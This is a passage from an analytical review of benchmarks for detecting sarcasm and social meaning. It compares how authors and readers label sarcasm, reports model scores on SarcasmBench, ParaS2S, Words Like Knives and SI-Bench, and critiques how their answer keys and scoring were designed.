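where *p*ₒ is the share of tweets on which two labels agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The three pairs of readers scored 0.36, 0.37 and 0.39. The table above allows the same calculation for the author's label and the readers' majority. Here *p*ₒ is 0.83 and *p*ₑ is 0.66, so κ is about 0.51. A majority vote is thus a better guide to the author's meaning than the readers' disagreements might suggest, but it is still a poor answer key.

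Readers can miss sarcasm when they don't know what prompted it. One tweet thanks a writer "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The person who posted it explained that the writer had berated them in public over whether they really had a flight to catch. A stranger who reads only the tweet sees a satisfied fan and couldn't discover the quarrel, however good they were at reading people.

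Earlier collections had relied on hashtags such as #sarcasm or on outside annotators, and the two methods often conflict. In one set of tweets, annotators who saw the text without its hashtags judged 58% of the tweets that had carried a sarcasm tag to be sincere. Oprea and Magdy's earlier paper, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), found that people's past tweets helped to predict sarcasm they had tagged themselves, but not sarcasm that outsiders perceived. Culture also affects these judgments, and Oprea and Magdy cite a study in which Indian and American annotators disagreed with each other more than with people from their own country.

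The label a test should use depends on the test's purpose. A shop that wants to know whether a customer is satisfied needs to know what the customer meant, because someone who complains sarcastically about a lost kettle wants a refund even if other readers miss the sarcasm. A moderator deciding whether a post is abusive also has to consider how other people will take it.

### Scores on sarcasm tests since 2024

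Models have done much worse on sarcasm labelled by its authors than on sarcasm marked by a hashtag. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *SarcasmBench*, tested 11 large language models on six existing collections. One of these was iSarcasmEval, a successor to iSarcasm that also uses authors' labels. They scored models with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of texts called sarcastic that are) and recall *R* (the share of sarcastic texts found):

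F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 11 models, scored 82.2 on a collection of tweets labelled by hashtag and 39.8 on iSarcasmEval. Part of this gap comes from the share of sarcastic texts, which is about 45% in the hashtag collection and 14% in iSarcasmEval. Random guessing scored 50.6 on the hashtag collection and 23.5 on iSarcasmEval. But GPT-4 Turbo beat guessing by about 32 points on the hashtag collection and 16 on iSarcasmEval, so the author-labelled sarcasm in iSarcasmEval was probably harder to detect.

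GPT-4 Turbo's score on iSarcasmEval rose to 52.3 when its prompt included two examples. The published percentages imply that it found 34 of the 38 sarcastic test items but also called 58 of the 261 sincere ones sarcastic, so its main error was mistaking sincerity for sarcasm. A customer service agent with the same tendency would misread some sincere thanks as sarcasm and apologise.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that large language models still trailed smaller models trained specially for the task, but their iSarcasmEval figures for the two groups do not seem comparable. RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, has a reported precision of 66.4% and recall of 57.5%. If these figures covered only the sarcastic texts, which make up 38 of the 299 items, its accuracy would be about 91%, but the reported accuracy is 78.9%. The figures are most likely averages over sarcastic and sincere texts. Calculated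 the same way, GPT-4 Turbo's score with two examples would be about 70, above RoBERTa's 63.5.

Scores on stipulated sarcasm have since come close to the maximum. In Haman's September 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the sarcasm in all 500 posts of an especially subtle set. The set contains only posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread, so the result exaggerates how much models have improved. Small models still did poorly, and Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4%.

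Other recent results are less favourable. *RAM-SD* (2026) calls large language models the frontier in sarcasm detection, but cites evaluations in which their results depended on the prompt's wording and they struggled with cultural nuances. In *Seeing is Not Understanding* (2025), a test that combines images and text, sarcasm was the hardest emotion for every model. On the most demanding task, GPT-5 scored highest on sarcasm, at 0.63, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.27. None of these results covers the models released in late 2026, which may do better. But they show that a score of 99% on sarcasm written and labelled by models is weak evidence of how a model will do on other sarcasm.

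### Sarcasm without obvious markers

Stock phrases can give sarcasm away. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, tried to remove such clues from a test of voice assistants. Their prompt for writing sarcastic remarks forbids "yeah right", scare quotes, words in capitals and exaggerated punctuation. Each sentence must read as positive but plausibly be sarcastic when spoken in the right tone.

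A language model then discarded any sentence that seemed more likely to be sincere than sarcastic, or the reverse. A speech program read each remaining sentence in both tones, and three human annotators kept only recordings with the right words and style. For example, when a user says "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!", a good assistant should accept the thanks if the tone is sincere and ask what was missing if it is sarcastic. The answer key is still stipulated, but the annotators confirmed that listeners can hear the difference.

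An assistant that ignores the voice typically gets 5 points for one version and 1 for the other, so its average is around 3. The table shows an automatic judge's scores for the sarcasm items.

| System | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Transcribes the speech and replies to the text alone | 3.01 |
| GPT-4o audio | 2.96 |
| Qwen2.5 Omni | 2.94 |
| Gemini | 3.26 |
| Kimi-Audio, after training on this task | 4.54 |
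| Told the correct tone | 4.79 |

Most assistants that could hear the voice did about as well as one that couldn't. Kimi-Audio scored 2.67 before training and higher afterward, and human raters also preferred the trained version. However, the same speech program produced the sarcasm for both training and testing, so the model may have learned how sarcasm sounds in that program's speech. Yang and colleagues also tested recordings of real people, but only for emotions such as anger and sadness.

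A text-only test cannot use tone of voice, so the meaning of a remark has to come from its words and the situation. Open insults reveal little about whether a system can infer that meaning. If a customer writes, "You idiots lost my kettle, put the money back on my card," the hostility is obvious and the request is literal, so a system that ignores the insult will choose the refund. Such an item can usefully show whether rudeness distracts the system, but it does not require the system to infer anything the customer left unsaid.

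A builder can test inference by using the same remark sincerely in one situation and sarcastically in another, such as a manager's greeting to a reformed employee and to a late one.

### The same words with a different past

In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) used this kind of design for quarrels between relatives, friends and couples. GPT-4 wrote 5,772 conversations and two backstories for each, one that made a chosen character look more sympathetic and one that made them look worse. For example, a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me." This sounds controlling with one backstory and expresses grief with the other.

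In a study with 91 participants, each person saw only sympathetic backstories or only unsympathetic ones, and two people rated each of 240 versions. Unsympathetic backstories reduced sympathy for the character by 0.92 in Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. They also made the character seem a more problematic communicator, by 0.55. Backstories affected ratings of individual lines less (0.23) than opinions of the speaker, so the mother's remark is probably an unusually strong example.

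People disagreed about whether a line was problematic even when they were given the backstory. Their agreement was 0.34 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The lines had no real speaker who could have settled the disagreement. That may be acceptable for this test, because Shen and colleagues define a problematic line by its potential to harm the listener, not by what the speaker meant.

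The three models in the study made poor use of the backstories. Giving them an unsympathetic backstory along with the conversation raised GPT-4o's F1 for rating lines from 43.0 to 45.6, but lowered Llama 4 Maverick's from 52.8 to 37.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45.3 to 37.4. Shen and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated the backstory as an excuse for harmful speech. Their error analysis is evidence against this, because Llama and Gemini rated these characters' lines as more problematic than people did. The two models seem to have judged the lines by the character's reputation. The answer key also limits all the F1 scores, because it averages the ratings of two people who often disagreed.

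Context can make people agree more about what a remark meant, but it matters how the test builder adds it. *Rethinking Social Cognition Benchmarks*, an anonymous and undated conference submission, took 120 items from a collection of author-labelled sarcasm and had GPT-4o write a conversation around each. One item, "Another gorgeous day in sunny Accrington!", could be sincere or sarcastic depending on the weather. With the conversations, agreement among ten participants per item rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha. People's average F1 against the original labels rose from 0.73 to 0.89, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.55 to 0.91.

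These gains are partly circular. GPT-4o was given each label before it wrote the conversation, and an automatic check rejected conversations that didn't fit. People may have agreed more because GPT-4o had written the conversation to match the label. The experiment shows that a model can make a sarcastic remark clear to human readers, which again supports the defence from fiction, but not that readers could have worked out what the original author meant from the real context. The ranking of the models also changed, but with context the three best scored 0.96 or 0.97 when they reasoned first, so their order means little.

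Tests can also handle disagreement by not requiring a single correct answer. *SocialNLI* (2025) uses dialogues from the sitcom *Friends*, chosen for their sarcasm and irony. A model reads a dialogue and a possible inference about it, then rates the inference's plausibility from 0 to 1. People rated 1,400 inferences about 70 of the dialogues in the same way.

Graded answers reward a system for being less confident when a remark is unclear. Suppose people give "the manager is annoyed" an average rating of 0.70, and one system answers 0.95 while another answers 0.70. If the answer key only marks the statement as true, both are right. If the score is the squared distance from the human rating, the first system has an error of 0.0625 and the second has none. But an average of 0.70 may hide a split between readers who are certain of opposite things, so test builders should publish the individual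 ratings along with the average.

### Real dialogues and the difference between analysis and reply

When a remark is unclear, a sensible listener can ask what it meant, but asking can't earn credit on a multiple-choice question. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) scored both the interpretation of a remark (literal theory of mind) and the response to it (functional theory of mind) on the same real conversations.

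The three researchers work at Hello Group, and their 2,221 dialogues come from a Chinese social networking app. Each dialogue ends with a message that is hard to answer, such as a sarcastic remark, a vague reply, a rejection or a test of the other person's sincerity. Two annotators had to agree on the type of situation before a dialogue entered the collection. The researchers removed personal details and shortened long conversations.

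For 312 of the dialogues, eight models explained the other person's motive, its cause and that person's emotional attitude, then planned and wrote a reply. They also wrote a reply without the analysis. A graduate student in psychology served as the human expert and did the same tasks. Three other graduate students scored everything 0, 5 or 10, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71. The table shows average scores for the expert and four of the models.

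| | Motive | Emotional attitude | Reply after analysis | Direct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.68 | 6.99 | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.04 | 9.06 | 5.73 | 5.94 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 7.62 | 8.95 | 5.32 | 5.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 7.65 | 5.07 | 4.54 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 2.63 | 4.61 | 4.63 | 5.00 |

The best models beat the expert at analysis, but no model wrote better replies than the expert. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character was by far the worst at explaining motives, yet its direct replies scored higher than GPT-4o's. A test of only how well models identify what the other person wanted would have ranked GPT-4o above Doubao, which is the wrong order for anyone choosing a conversation partner.

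The scoring rules account for part of this pattern. An analysis that is largely correct but superficial gets 5 points, and only one with "deep insight" gets 10. The models wrote longer and more detailed explanations than the expert, so they may have won points for thoroughness without being right more often. The reply scores also reflect a particular idea of social skill. A safe, fluent but passive reply gets 5, and full marks require taking the lead and showing personal charisma. Someone who understood a sarcastic remark and chose to let it pass would lose half the points, so a low reply score is weak evidence of poor understanding.

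Models that scored higher on average for motive, cause and attitude also tended to give better direct replies, with a rank correlation of about 0.67 across the eight models. With so few models, this could be chance, but it hardly suggests that understanding and acting are separate abilities. Huang, Zhao and Gao also report that analysing first made replies worse, since raters preferred the direct reply more often for every model. But the average score was higher after analysis for three of the eight, including GPT-4o, so the harm was not consistent.

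Models were worst at analysing irony, sarcasm, euphemism, ambiguity and vagueness. They did better when the other person openly challenged them, for instance by demanding proof of commitment. If this pattern holds in customer service, an openly quarrelsome persona would test models on something they already do fairly well.

The dialogues in SI-Bench are real, but the researchers had graduate students judge what the messages meant instead of asking the people who wrote them. On Twitter, outside readers missed almost a third of the intended sarcasm. The graduate students should do better because they can read the preceding conversation, but nobody has measured by how much. Their agreement of 0.71 shows that they read the messages in similar ways, but those readings could still be wrong.

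It is also unknown whether models would rank in the same order on real dialogues as on machine-written ones, because Huang, Zhao and Gao did not run their eight models on a machine-written test. The Chinese version of DialogBench would make this comparison fairly easy. The comparison would be most informative if people who had not seen either test's answer key first answered a sample of questions from both.
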